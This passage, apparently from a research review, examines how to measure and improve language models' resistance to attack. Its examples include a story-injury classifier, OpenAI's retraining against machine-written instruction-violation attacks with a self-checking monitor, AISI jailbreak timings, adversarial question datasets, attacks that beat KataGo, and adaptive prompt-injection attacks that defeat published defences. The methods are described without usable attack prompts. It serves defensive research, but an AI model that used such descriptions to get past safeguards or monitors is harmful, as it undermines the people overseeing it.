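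Effort per break, measured in minutes, attempts or computing time, includes the effort spent on discarded ideas. It is the reciprocal of the discovery rate, so a team that finds two breaks an hour spends half an hour on each, on average. A developer can compare it with the time or money that a real attacker is likely to have, which is hard to do with a percentage. But a reliable estimate requires a fair number of breaks, since one based on ten could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Changes in the attackers' skill or pay also distort effort per break as much as they distort a fooling rate.

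### Searches that end without a break

Leaving failed searches out of the average makes a model look easier to break than it is. Suppose five people each search for up to an hour. Three find a break, after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the other two find nothing. The successful searches took 20 minutes on average. But the group spent 10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 60 = 180 minutes to find three breaks, an average of 60 minutes per break. The error grows as a model improves, because more searches fail.

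Statisticians call a search "censored" if it stops before finding a break, because we know only that success would have taken longer. If the chance of success stays the same from minute to minute, the standard estimate of the average time per break, m, is the total search time divided by the number of breaks. The chance of finding a break within time t is then 1 − e^(−t/m).

If nobody finds a break, the average time per break, m, can't be calculated, but the formula still gives a lower limit for it. If m were 10 hours, the chance of searching for 30 hours without success would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So after 30 unsuccessful hours, the developer can say with 95% confidence that these attackers need at least 10 hours per break on average, though other attackers might need less.

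The constant chance of success is a rough assumption, since people may use up their best ideas early or learn as they go. A developer can avoid this assumption by reporting the share of searches that succeed within ten minutes and within an hour.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a system that never failed, even under attack. They had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth, and trained a classifier to discard any continuation that introduced a physical injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A break is a continuation that people judge to contain an injury but that the classifier lets through.

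The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages, about a tenth of them with injuries. The researchers then collected three kinds of attack and trained a new classifier after each:

| Attack | Passages added to the training data | Share that people judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors wrote passages by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 reworded the handwritten passages | 12,514 | 21% |
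| Contractors rewrote passages with the word-suggestion tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The low share for the reworded passages suggests that GPT-3 often left out the injury when it reworded them. Each time the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary passages, so the later classifiers did not have more training data.

The classifier estimates the probability that each passage contains an injury. While collecting training data, the researchers let a passage through if it scored below 5%. For the final tests they lowered the limit to about 0.2%, which made the filter reject around a quarter of harmless passages. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another sentence whenever the filter rejected one. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strict limit. All four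 classifiers had a similar limit, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

In one recorded attack on the classifier trained on the handwritten attacks, the attacker started with a character who expects to search through more than a hundred bodies, which the classifier scored at 67%. After 19 minutes of swapping and adding words, the attacker had lowered the score to 0.6%, well under the old limit. Getting it to 0.2% took another four minutes, including one edit that raised the score to 7%.

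### Twice as long per break

These are the average times per break, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Original classifier | Classifier trained on all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

With the tool, the time needed to find a failure rose at each of the three retrainings, so each kind of attack data probably helped. Without the tool, the time rose by an estimated factor of 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5), but this estimate comes from a smaller experiment and is less certain.

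For the main comparison, the researchers collected 14 days of work. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes. The researchers divided all the time spent rewriting against a classifier, including time on unsuccessful searches, by the number of successful rewrites. They assigned the classifiers at random and hid which was which. They also rescaled the scores so that the limit always appeared as 5% and contractors could not use it to recognise a version.

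The researchers also ran each set of successful rewrites on all four classifiers, in effect a saved-version test. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had beaten the earlier ones. The rewrites that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of those failures existed before the retraining. Depletion and displacement therefore seem to have happened together, since retraining removed many of the failures that contractors used to find, and the contractors then found other existing failures that took about twice as long to reach.

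### Milder breaks, and a death found in an hour

The breaks also became less serious. One researcher, without knowing which classifier each text had fooled, rated ten texts per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). The average rating was lower for the later classifiers. In the worst text from the original classifier's sample, a character has lost his only hand, while the worst from the final classifier's sample implies that someone's father died at some earlier time.

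Ten texts per classifier is a small sample. The contractors also had a reason to write borderline cases, because it is easier to lower the score while keeping an injury in the text if the injury is vague. The people who checked these attacks disagreed on about 10% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, the checkers had no "unsure" option and labelled many doubtful cases as injuries. The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to find any break, and many of the breaks were weak. If the later breaks were milder, the time needed to find an equally serious one probably more than doubled.

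However, a member of the research team found a serious break in the retrained system after about an hour with the same tool. The break reads "His heart exploded, and he died instantly", followed by an odd list of military suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues say that the researchers used different strategies from the contractors. So the contractors' breaks were mild partly because of how they searched, and someone who searched differently could still find serious failures. The hour comes from a single search that happened to succeed and is not an estimate of the average time, but the success shows that the system was not reliable in the worst case.

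Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, gave a more critical account that September in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had since found another serious failure in about 40 minutes. Retraining had also not measurably reduced failures on ordinary passages, where each classifier missed only two or three injuries out of 2,447.

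dmz also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise texts made with the tool. This would make attacks of that kind harder without making the classifier better at understanding injuries. The similar gain without the tool counts somewhat against this explanation, but only somewhat, because the training data included handwritten attacks as well. And the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the tool's texts. With a limit of 50% instead of 0.2%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of them, although people had judged most of them injurious.

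He also thought the team had retrained too rarely. It updated the target only once while contractors were using the tool, and many of them kept repeating a few simple tricks. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining might have blocked those tricks and forced the contractors to explore. He concluded that the project gave little evidence about what a better-run version could achieve. That seems fair, because the experiment shows that a few retrainings doubled the work for one group of people, but not how much of that work came from having to abandon a favourite trick.

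### Attempts per break in OpenAI's experiment

*IH-Challenge* retrained GPT-5-Mini on attacks written by a second language model, not on failures that people found. This attacker, which had no safety training, wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini violate a higher-priority instruction. It tried each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, received the result, and revised the message within a fixed number of tries. A short piece of code judged the answers, for example by checking whether they contained a secret PIN. The 127 human attackers took part only after training, so their results measure how well resistance to a program's attacks carries over to people's attacks, not whether repeated human rounds help.

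After retraining, the workers' average rose from 32.8 to 52.4 attempts per task. This looks like an increase in effort of only 60%, but these averages mix searches that succeeded with searches that failed. Multiplying them by the number of tasks gives the total number of attempts, which can then be divided by the number of tasks that workers broke:

| Version | Tasks | Tasks broken | Attempts per broken task |
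|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 98 | 91 |
| Retrained model | 265 | 31 | 448 |
| Retrained model with a monitor | 268 | 19 | 608 |

By this measure, retraining made a break about five times as hard to find. *IH-Challenge* reports success rates per attempt of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, which would imply lower figures of roughly 67, 250 and 500 attempts per break. The published rates may be averages over tasks, which would give a task broken on the second attempt as much weight as one still unbroken after a hundred. They may also count several successes on the same task.

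The monitor, the retrained model checking its own answers, raised the effort needed to find a break by about another third, but 31 and 19 breaks are too few to be sure that it helped at all. If each break is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the increase is a factor of about 0.8 to 2.4 for the monitor and about 3.3 to 7.4 for retraining. Most of the measured improvement came from retraining. However, the workers never attacked the original model with a monitor added, so this experiment doesn't show how much a monitor would achieve alone.

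The monitor was more clearly useful against a program that kept learning. In a separate test, OpenAI took a version of GPT-5 without safety training and trained it to attack the retrained model, which no longer changed. The attacker's success rate rose gradually from a low level on all three sets of tasks, and adding the monitor kept it lower on all of them. In tests with fixed collections of attacks, added safeguards had helped the retrained model little, and some had made it less robust. A program that can keep training spends much of its effort at the start, and later breaks take less effort as it improves.

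### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of chat models before and after release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The testers tried to get answers about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

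The size of this difference is hard to interpret. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. A developer could produce much of such an increase just by blocking publicly known attacks, because the next attacker would then have to develop a new one. This does hinder people who only copy jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence of how many failures remain.

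The two systems also differed in more than their training. AISI credits several changes together, including new methods of safety training, monitors that watch conversations in real time, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example of such a monitor. With a monitor in place, an attacker has to get past two defences with one message, which can take much longer even if the chat model's failures haven't changed. To measure the effect of retraining separately, testers would have to attack the old and new models both with and without the monitor. The comparison doesn't do this, so the factor of 40 applies to the whole product and should not be credited to retraining.

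The difference matters most when people can download a model and run it themselves. They can switch off a separate monitor, and AISI reports that they can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. According to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), downloadable models are 15 times easier to compromise than those that stay on a company's servers.

Protection also varies by subject within a single model. Davies describes a model that his team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and in about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Someone who only wants an embarrassing answer to post can switch to a less protected subject, but an attacker who wants dangerous biological information cannot. A developer who measured only protection against biological misuse would miss this switch.

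AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The seven hours is therefore only how long safeguards delayed an expert working by hand. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, measured in units of Nvidia's A100 chip, searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This would take about 80 years on one A100. The company also says that it will keep searching after release, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a remedy and tests again. Calculating the GPU time per jailbreak would also require the number of jailbreaks that the search found.

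### What a doubling means for different attackers

Doubling the average time needed to find a break noticeably lowers a casual attacker's chance of success. Suppose someone without a tool gives up after ten minutes, and the chance of success is constant over time. If a break takes 20 minutes on average, this person has a 39% chance of finding one. If it takes 44 minutes, the chance falls to 20%. But if a hundred such people try independently, about 20 will still succeed, and any of them can post the result. A larger increase, from an average of ten minutes per break to seven hours, lowers the chance for someone willing to spend an hour from nearly 100% to 13%.

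Paid attackers keep working when failures take twice as long to find, so the doubling mostly raises the cost of each failure. In an eight-hour day with Redwood's tool, a contractor would find about 37 breaks in the original classifier and 18 in the retrained one. That would make little difference to a criminal group that needs only one break, but the developer's red-team budget would buy half as many breaks for the next round of training. Better tools, like Redwood's, can offset much of that loss.

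If the number of attempts needed doubles, the owner of an automated attacker can keep the search time the same by renting twice as many machines, and the program may improve with practice. Extra attempts are a bigger problem for the attacker if they risk detection. AISI notes that some developers try to detect and ban malicious users. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance that the developer closes the account. If a break takes 91 attempts on average, the attacker succeeds before losing the account about 53% of the time. At 448 attempts, this falls to 18%. Retraining and account bans therefore reinforce each other, at least until the attacker opens more accounts or practises on an unmonitored copy of the model.

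## Controlled experiments on whether the gains carry over

If Redwood's classifier had partly learned to recognise texts made with the contractors' tool, as dmz suspected, that part of the gain would do little against people who attack in some other way. Researchers use the word "transfer" for gains that extend beyond the training examples, and they can test for it in four ways:

- New inputs in the same attack style. A model that trained on role-play about film villains should also resist role-play about other characters.
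- New attackers. The model should resist people whose attacks were not in its training data.
- Breaks found against another model. If an old model's breaks also help its replacement, the developer can keep using them.
- Ordinary data from other sources. Nobody wrote these inputs to fool a model, so they are usually the closest of the four to everyday use.

Wallace and colleagues found gains on their ten passages, but these gains did not carry over to outside datasets.

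Each test also needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. More data of almost any kind can improve a model, so without this comparison a developer can't tell whether the attacks helped more than ordinary examples would have.

### Breaks from weaker and stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked workers to read Wikipedia passages and write questions that a model would get wrong. Each answer had to be a phrase in the passage, as in SQuAD, the dataset the researchers had used to train the models. They scored the model's answers using F1, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words match those in the correct answer. The worker won if the model scored 40 or less.

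They ran the experiment separately with three target models: BiDAF, which is an older and weaker design, BERT, and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The researchers then trained new models on 10,000 breaks against one of the targets, or on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD questions | BiDAF breaks | BERT breaks | RoBERTa breaks |
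|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF breaks | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT breaks | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa breaks | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on BiDAF breaks (questions people wrote that BiDAF got wrong) raised RoBERTa's score on RoBERTa breaks from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on RoBERTa breaks did. This gain can't come from weaknesses that only RoBERTa has, because the people who wrote the BiDAF questions were not attacking RoBERTa. Old breaks can therefore stay useful after a developer moves to a stronger model. But a weak model may be unable to learn from breaks. BiDAF scored 11.6 on BiDAF breaks after training on other BiDAF breaks, and 15.7 after training on ordinary questions.

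The stronger the model that the training questions had broken, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after ordinary training but 72.1 after training on questions that had broken RoBERTa itself. The pattern was similar on NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, where it scored 62.8 after training on SQuAD questions, 66.9 after training on questions that had broken the weaker model BiDAF, and 61.6 after training on those that had broken RoBERTa.

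The loss on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the breaks to the full set of about 88,000 SQuAD training questions. RoBERTa then scored at least 86.5 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without any breaks, and its score on RoBERTa breaks rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. The ordinary training and test questions both came from SQuAD, though, so the result may not hold for ordinary questions from other datasets. Different people also wrote the SQuAD questions, in an earlier project, so some of the differences in the table may be due to the writers.

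### Randomly assigning the writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that doubt by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and earned 75 cents per passage for writing five questions. Workers who faced a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

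The researchers matched the training sets passage by passage. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. The second set received two of the same five questions picked at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third received two random questions about that passage from the group without a model. Each set therefore had about 11,300 questions, with the same number on each passage, so neither size nor subject can explain a difference between them. They built three more sets of about 14,600 questions each for ELECTRA in the same way.

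They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and averaged the results. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match score, the percentage of its answers that exactly match the correct answer. The first three tests use the breaks that Bartolo and colleagues had collected.

| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attempts |
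|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa breaks | 12.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT breaks | 20.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| BiDAF breaks | 40.0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| DROP, an outside dataset | 24.4 | 34.1 | 38.1 |
| Average of 11 other outside datasets | 45.7 | 38.3 | 43.0 |

Training RoBERTa on the questions that fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its scores on the three sets of breaks by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (The paper's text gives the last two gains as 9.3 and 6.2.) The gains carried over to attacks from an earlier project, including attacks on other models. But BERT trained on the same questions gained at most two points on these sets and lost five on the BiDAF breaks.

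The outside datasets came from a 2019 competition and include questions about biomedicine, news and school textbooks. On eleven of the twelve, RoBERTa did worse after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On trivia questions, for example, it scored 37.0 instead of 47.0. The exception was DROP, whose writers had also worked against a model. BERT did worse on all twelve. With the questions that fooled ELECTRA, RoBERTa's average score over the twelve datasets fell by about two points instead of six.

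Few developers would train only on questions that fooled a model, so Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 questions they had used to train the target models. Compared with training on the original questions alone, adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on ten of the twelve outside datasets, while adding ordinary questions raised it on eight. BERT started from much lower scores, and both kinds of question helped it on most of the datasets, but ordinary questions helped more on eleven of the twelve.

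However, adding the fooling questions lowered RoBERTa's score on held-out questions from the original dataset by less than one point, which fits the SQuAD result. Mixing in ordinary data seems to protect a model on inputs similar to that data, but much less on unfamiliar ones.

### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

Someone trying to fool a model writes differently even when the attempt fails. Training RoBERTa on random samples of these attempts improved its scores on the three sets of questions that had fooled models about as much as training on only the successful questions did. On the eleven other outside datasets, its scores fell by less than three points on average with the random samples, compared with about seven with the successful questions alone. So roughly two thirds of the loss on those datasets came from keeping only the questions that worked.

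Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to attack a model may matter more than succeeding, so a developer who discards failed attacks may be throwing away good training data. This suggestion has limits, because a failed attack in their study was still a sensible question with an answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) compared machine-written attacks on language models, choosing either the 16 best or the 16 worst of 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour. Robustness was 78% after training on the best and 39% after training on the worst. The worst candidates didn't work even on an undefended model, so training on them probably did little to prepare the model for real attacks.

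### Why ordinary questions suffered

One explanation is that the questions that fooled the model covered too few kinds. Workers who earn a bonus each time they fool the model soon stop asking questions it can answer. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. A model trained on the questions that succeeded therefore sees fewer questions about dates and names, which ordinary users often ask about.

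Bartolo and colleagues found a larger change. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of the BiDAF breaks. Their results also suggest that the question types in the training data affect where gains appear. Comparisons made up 11% of the BiDAF breaks, 1% of the BERT breaks and 3% of the RoBERTa breaks. They make up 60% of DROP questions, and RoBERTa improved more on DROP when trained on the BiDAF breaks than on either of the other two sets.

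Wrong or disputed answers are another possible cause. When Bartolo and colleagues had up to three other people try each test question, at least one matched the writer's answer for 88% of the BiDAF breaks and 83% of the RoBERTa breaks. They did not check the training questions, which probably include a similar share of bad questions. Kaushik and colleagues had outsiders check only about a fifth of their questions, so many of the breaks they counted were not confirmed.

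Collecting only apparent failures concentrates bad labels, as in Shirali and colleagues' analysis. The successful attempts therefore probably contained a larger share of bad questions than the random samples of attempts, which would also explain why the random samples did less damage. The experiment can't separate this effect from the change in question types, but retraining on a fully checked set would help.

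Kaushik and colleagues matched the sizes of the sets, so a shortage of data can't by itself explain the difference. But a model may need more examples to learn from questions that fool models than from ordinary ones, and their set of BERT-fooling questions had only about three per passage. Even Wallace and colleagues, who had far more statements per passage, got better results from ordinary data in the early rounds. With many more BERT-fooling questions, Kaushik's study might have found that they eventually did as well as ordinary ones too.

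### Using a program to multiply human attacks

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried to generate more attacks from a fixed number of human ones. They trained T5, a text-generating model, on about 16,900 first-round examples from Adversarial NLI to write similar statements. The simpler of their two generators took a passage and a label and imitated what a human attacker would write. The other also used a small classifier to steer the wording toward the intended label.

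The steered generator often recombined phrases from its training data. From one statement about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort, it produced a claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown. The researchers added such statements to BERT's training data and measured its accuracy on human attacks from all three rounds:

| Added to the first-round human attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
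|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Attacks from the simpler generator | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Attacks from the steered generator | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| Human attacks with words swapped by a program | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |

BERT did no better than chance (33%) on the later rounds until it trained on imitations of the attacks. When the steered generator learned from ordinary inference data instead of attacks, BERT's accuracy on those rounds stayed close to 33%.

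About 1,000 human examples were enough to produce a useful generator. With 1,024 examples, accuracy rose to 36.5% on round two and 36.1% on round three, though on round one it fell slightly below the 44.1% BERT reached without imitations. Only the generator was limited to 1,024 examples. The classifier appears to have trained on the full first round as well, so a developer with only 1,000 attacks in total might do worse.

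It isn't clear what BERT learned from the imitations. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 statements from each generator and found that 78% of the steered generator's were labeled correctly, but only 39% of the simpler one's. Yet both generators helped about equally on round three, so BERT may mainly have learned the attackers' habits of phrasing, like Nie and colleagues' model that was never given the passages.

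The gains were less certain for hate speech. Sinha and colleagues measured the chance that the classifier gives a random hateful entry a higher score than a random harmless one. This chance rose from 0.76 to as much as 0.84 on the round the generators had imitated, but on later rounds it rose by at most 0.02, about the size of the measurement error.

Nobody attacked the newly trained models either. The later rounds contain old attacks on other models, so they don't measure how long people would need to find new ones. Accuracy on ordinary inference data also fell, as it did on the outside datasets in the question-answering study.

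### Experiments with newer models

The systems in all these experiments with human attackers are far weaker than current chat models. Bartolo and colleagues thought a stronger model might learn more from difficult questions, and RoBERTa did learn from successful attacks that didn't help BiDAF. A current model might therefore lose less on ordinary inputs, but the recent controlled comparisons mostly use programs rather than people as attackers.

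*CHASE* (2026) compared two sources of attacks for training a language model, keeping the rest of the training the same. One source was PAIR, a program that refines a prompt over repeated tries, and the other was an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Training on PAIR's attacks worked well against PAIR, but across all the attack methods it reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for training on the attacking model's attacks. The gap was widest for methods that work least like PAIR.

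In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), gains also depended on how similar the attacks looked. Training on one family of attacks that insert a sentence naming an answer option cut the success rate of unfamiliar inserted sentences by 30 points, but cut that of attacks using Unicode characters by only about two. Training on another family made a held-out kind of attack 6.2 points more successful. Outside text, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training on attacks against several models does not fully make up for a change in the source of the data.

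The results of *IH-Challenge* are more encouraging. After GPT-5-Mini trained against a program, it also resisted attacks from unfamiliar sources and did better on several tasks outside its training set. On one test where a user's message conflicts with the developer's instructions, its share of correct responses rose from 76% to 91%. Its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed. But in ordinary chat, its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

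These losses are small, and the researchers had mixed in some ordinary tasks to limit them. But they compared the retrained model only with the original. Adding a third version, given the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks, would show whether training on the attacks caused the losses and how much of the gain depended on it.

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to either attack a model or write normally, but none of these newer experiments does. Recruitment need not be an obstacle. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a randomized experiment built on a game in which players try to get a password out of a chat model, collected nearly 280,000 prompts from 15,448 people in about five weeks.

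## New kinds of attack after a fix in chat models and Go programs

Most tests of transfer replay old attacks. But attackers who notice that an attack has stopped working can adjust its details or switch to another style, so researchers also have to give attackers time to work on the fixed model.

The board game Go offers the cleanest test of this kind because the rules settle who has won, so there are no disputed breaks.

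### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations before each move. It is already superhuman with 64 search steps per move, and users can let it search much longer.

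Researchers nevertheless trained a program that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move. In these games, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the ring. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers learned the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

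Novices can learn to defend against the trick once someone explains it, so it seemed a promising target for retraining. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They played each defended program against the original attacker, then trained new attackers against it.

### Practice on the known trick

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker never beat the retrained KataGo, but it won 92% of games after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the new version. This extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence.

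KataGo's developer kept adding positions, and researchers kept training new attackers that used the ring trick:

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on such positions more than twice as much as the May version, yet it lost more often. Its attacker had also trained more, so the extra losses don't mean that KataGo had become weaker.

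Tseng and colleagues trained one new attacker from a partly trained copy of the original so that it would explore more, and it found a different weakness. It learned to create a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps per move. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attack worked less well than the ring trick when KataGo searched for longer.

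### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between retraining KataGo and retraining the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the new version of KataGo.

Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 steps per move. It usually beat all the earlier attackers too, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

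The last attacker won 42% of games against the final version when that version searched 65,536 steps per move. Training the attacker took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the program it was attacking. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had not played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 steps against the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it had time to search.

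Every attacker in the series used the ring trick, but the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it varied. A person who knows the trick finds all these versions about equally easy to handle, but each one beat KataGo again. The later attackers also beat the earlier versions of KataGo, so most of the failures they exploited probably existed before the retraining. This is displacement within a single attack style, and new variations still worked after nine rounds.

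For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, which analyses the board by combining small local patterns, so it might have trouble judging a large ring. They trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it reached the level of top human players. It still lost 2.5% of games at 512 steps per move to the original attacker, which had never played against it. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots may never learn about them.

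These attackers were programs that could run any position through the defended program's network, which a human opponent cannot do. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs, but copying an attack is easier than discovering one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing power as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Their experiment does not indicate how large that collection would have to be.

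### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

A developer of a chat model can try to block a whole style of jailbreak as soon as the first example appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six published styles, including requests written in code and conversations that drift toward a forbidden subject. For each style, they showed a language model a successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. They then used the examples and imitations in five defences.

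The best defence retrained a filter that checks each message before it reaches the chat model. Given one example of each attack style, it cut the average success rate of further attacks in the same form by 99.6%, and that of altered forms, such as requests in a different code, by 93.6%. Across both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter trained without imitations of the examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on all the imitations. Ordinary users noticed little difference, because the researchers adjusted the filter to keep its refusal rate about the same.

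Another defence had a language model write text-matching rules, which block messages containing certain patterns of characters. These rules were also very effective against attacks in the observed form, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the altered forms.

The 93.6% is weak evidence of how the filter would handle entirely new attacks, because each altered form belonged to a style the filter had already seen. The test attacks also came from a fixed collection, so no attacker tried to get around the retrained filter. In the Go experiments, the defended program did almost perfectly at the corresponding stage, before the attackers had adapted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it.

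### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The reported attack success rate was originally near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

Three of the defences involved training a model on known attacks. One, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Nasr and colleagues tested it in simulated office and travel tasks, first with a fixed attack template and then with a search program that used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts in response to feedback, for up to 800 attempts per task.

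| Model | Success of the fixed template | Success of the search program | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training made attacks that copied the fixed template seven times less likely to succeed. The search program, which adapts its attacks, still succeeded almost every time, but it typically needed more than twice as many attempts. The test was demanding because Meta SecAlign had learned from simple templates in tasks without tools, whereas these tasks involved tools. The other two defences of this type did no better. A different program, which improved by reinforcement learning, beat one of them in every case tried and the other on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests.

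Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded against every one, while the program succeeded against 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them attacked each combination and the program had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded against about 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

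Success rates per attempt are more mixed. One defence runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious actions that it repeats. With this defence, participants' success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, but against GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting it rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. With a filter called PromptGuard, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so this rise probably reflects practice or a change in who was attacking. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it took, so their results are strong evidence about worst-case reliability but much weaker evidence about effort.

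The attackers rarely needed a new type of attack. The attacks that worked against defences that only add instructions to the prompt were the same types that worked with no defence. Against models trained on known attacks, the reinforcement-learning program mostly wrote text that looked like instructions from the system itself. The search program disguised its attacks in many ways, but at a glance Nasr and colleagues saw no strategy that wasn't already in the research literature or on the internet.

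### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

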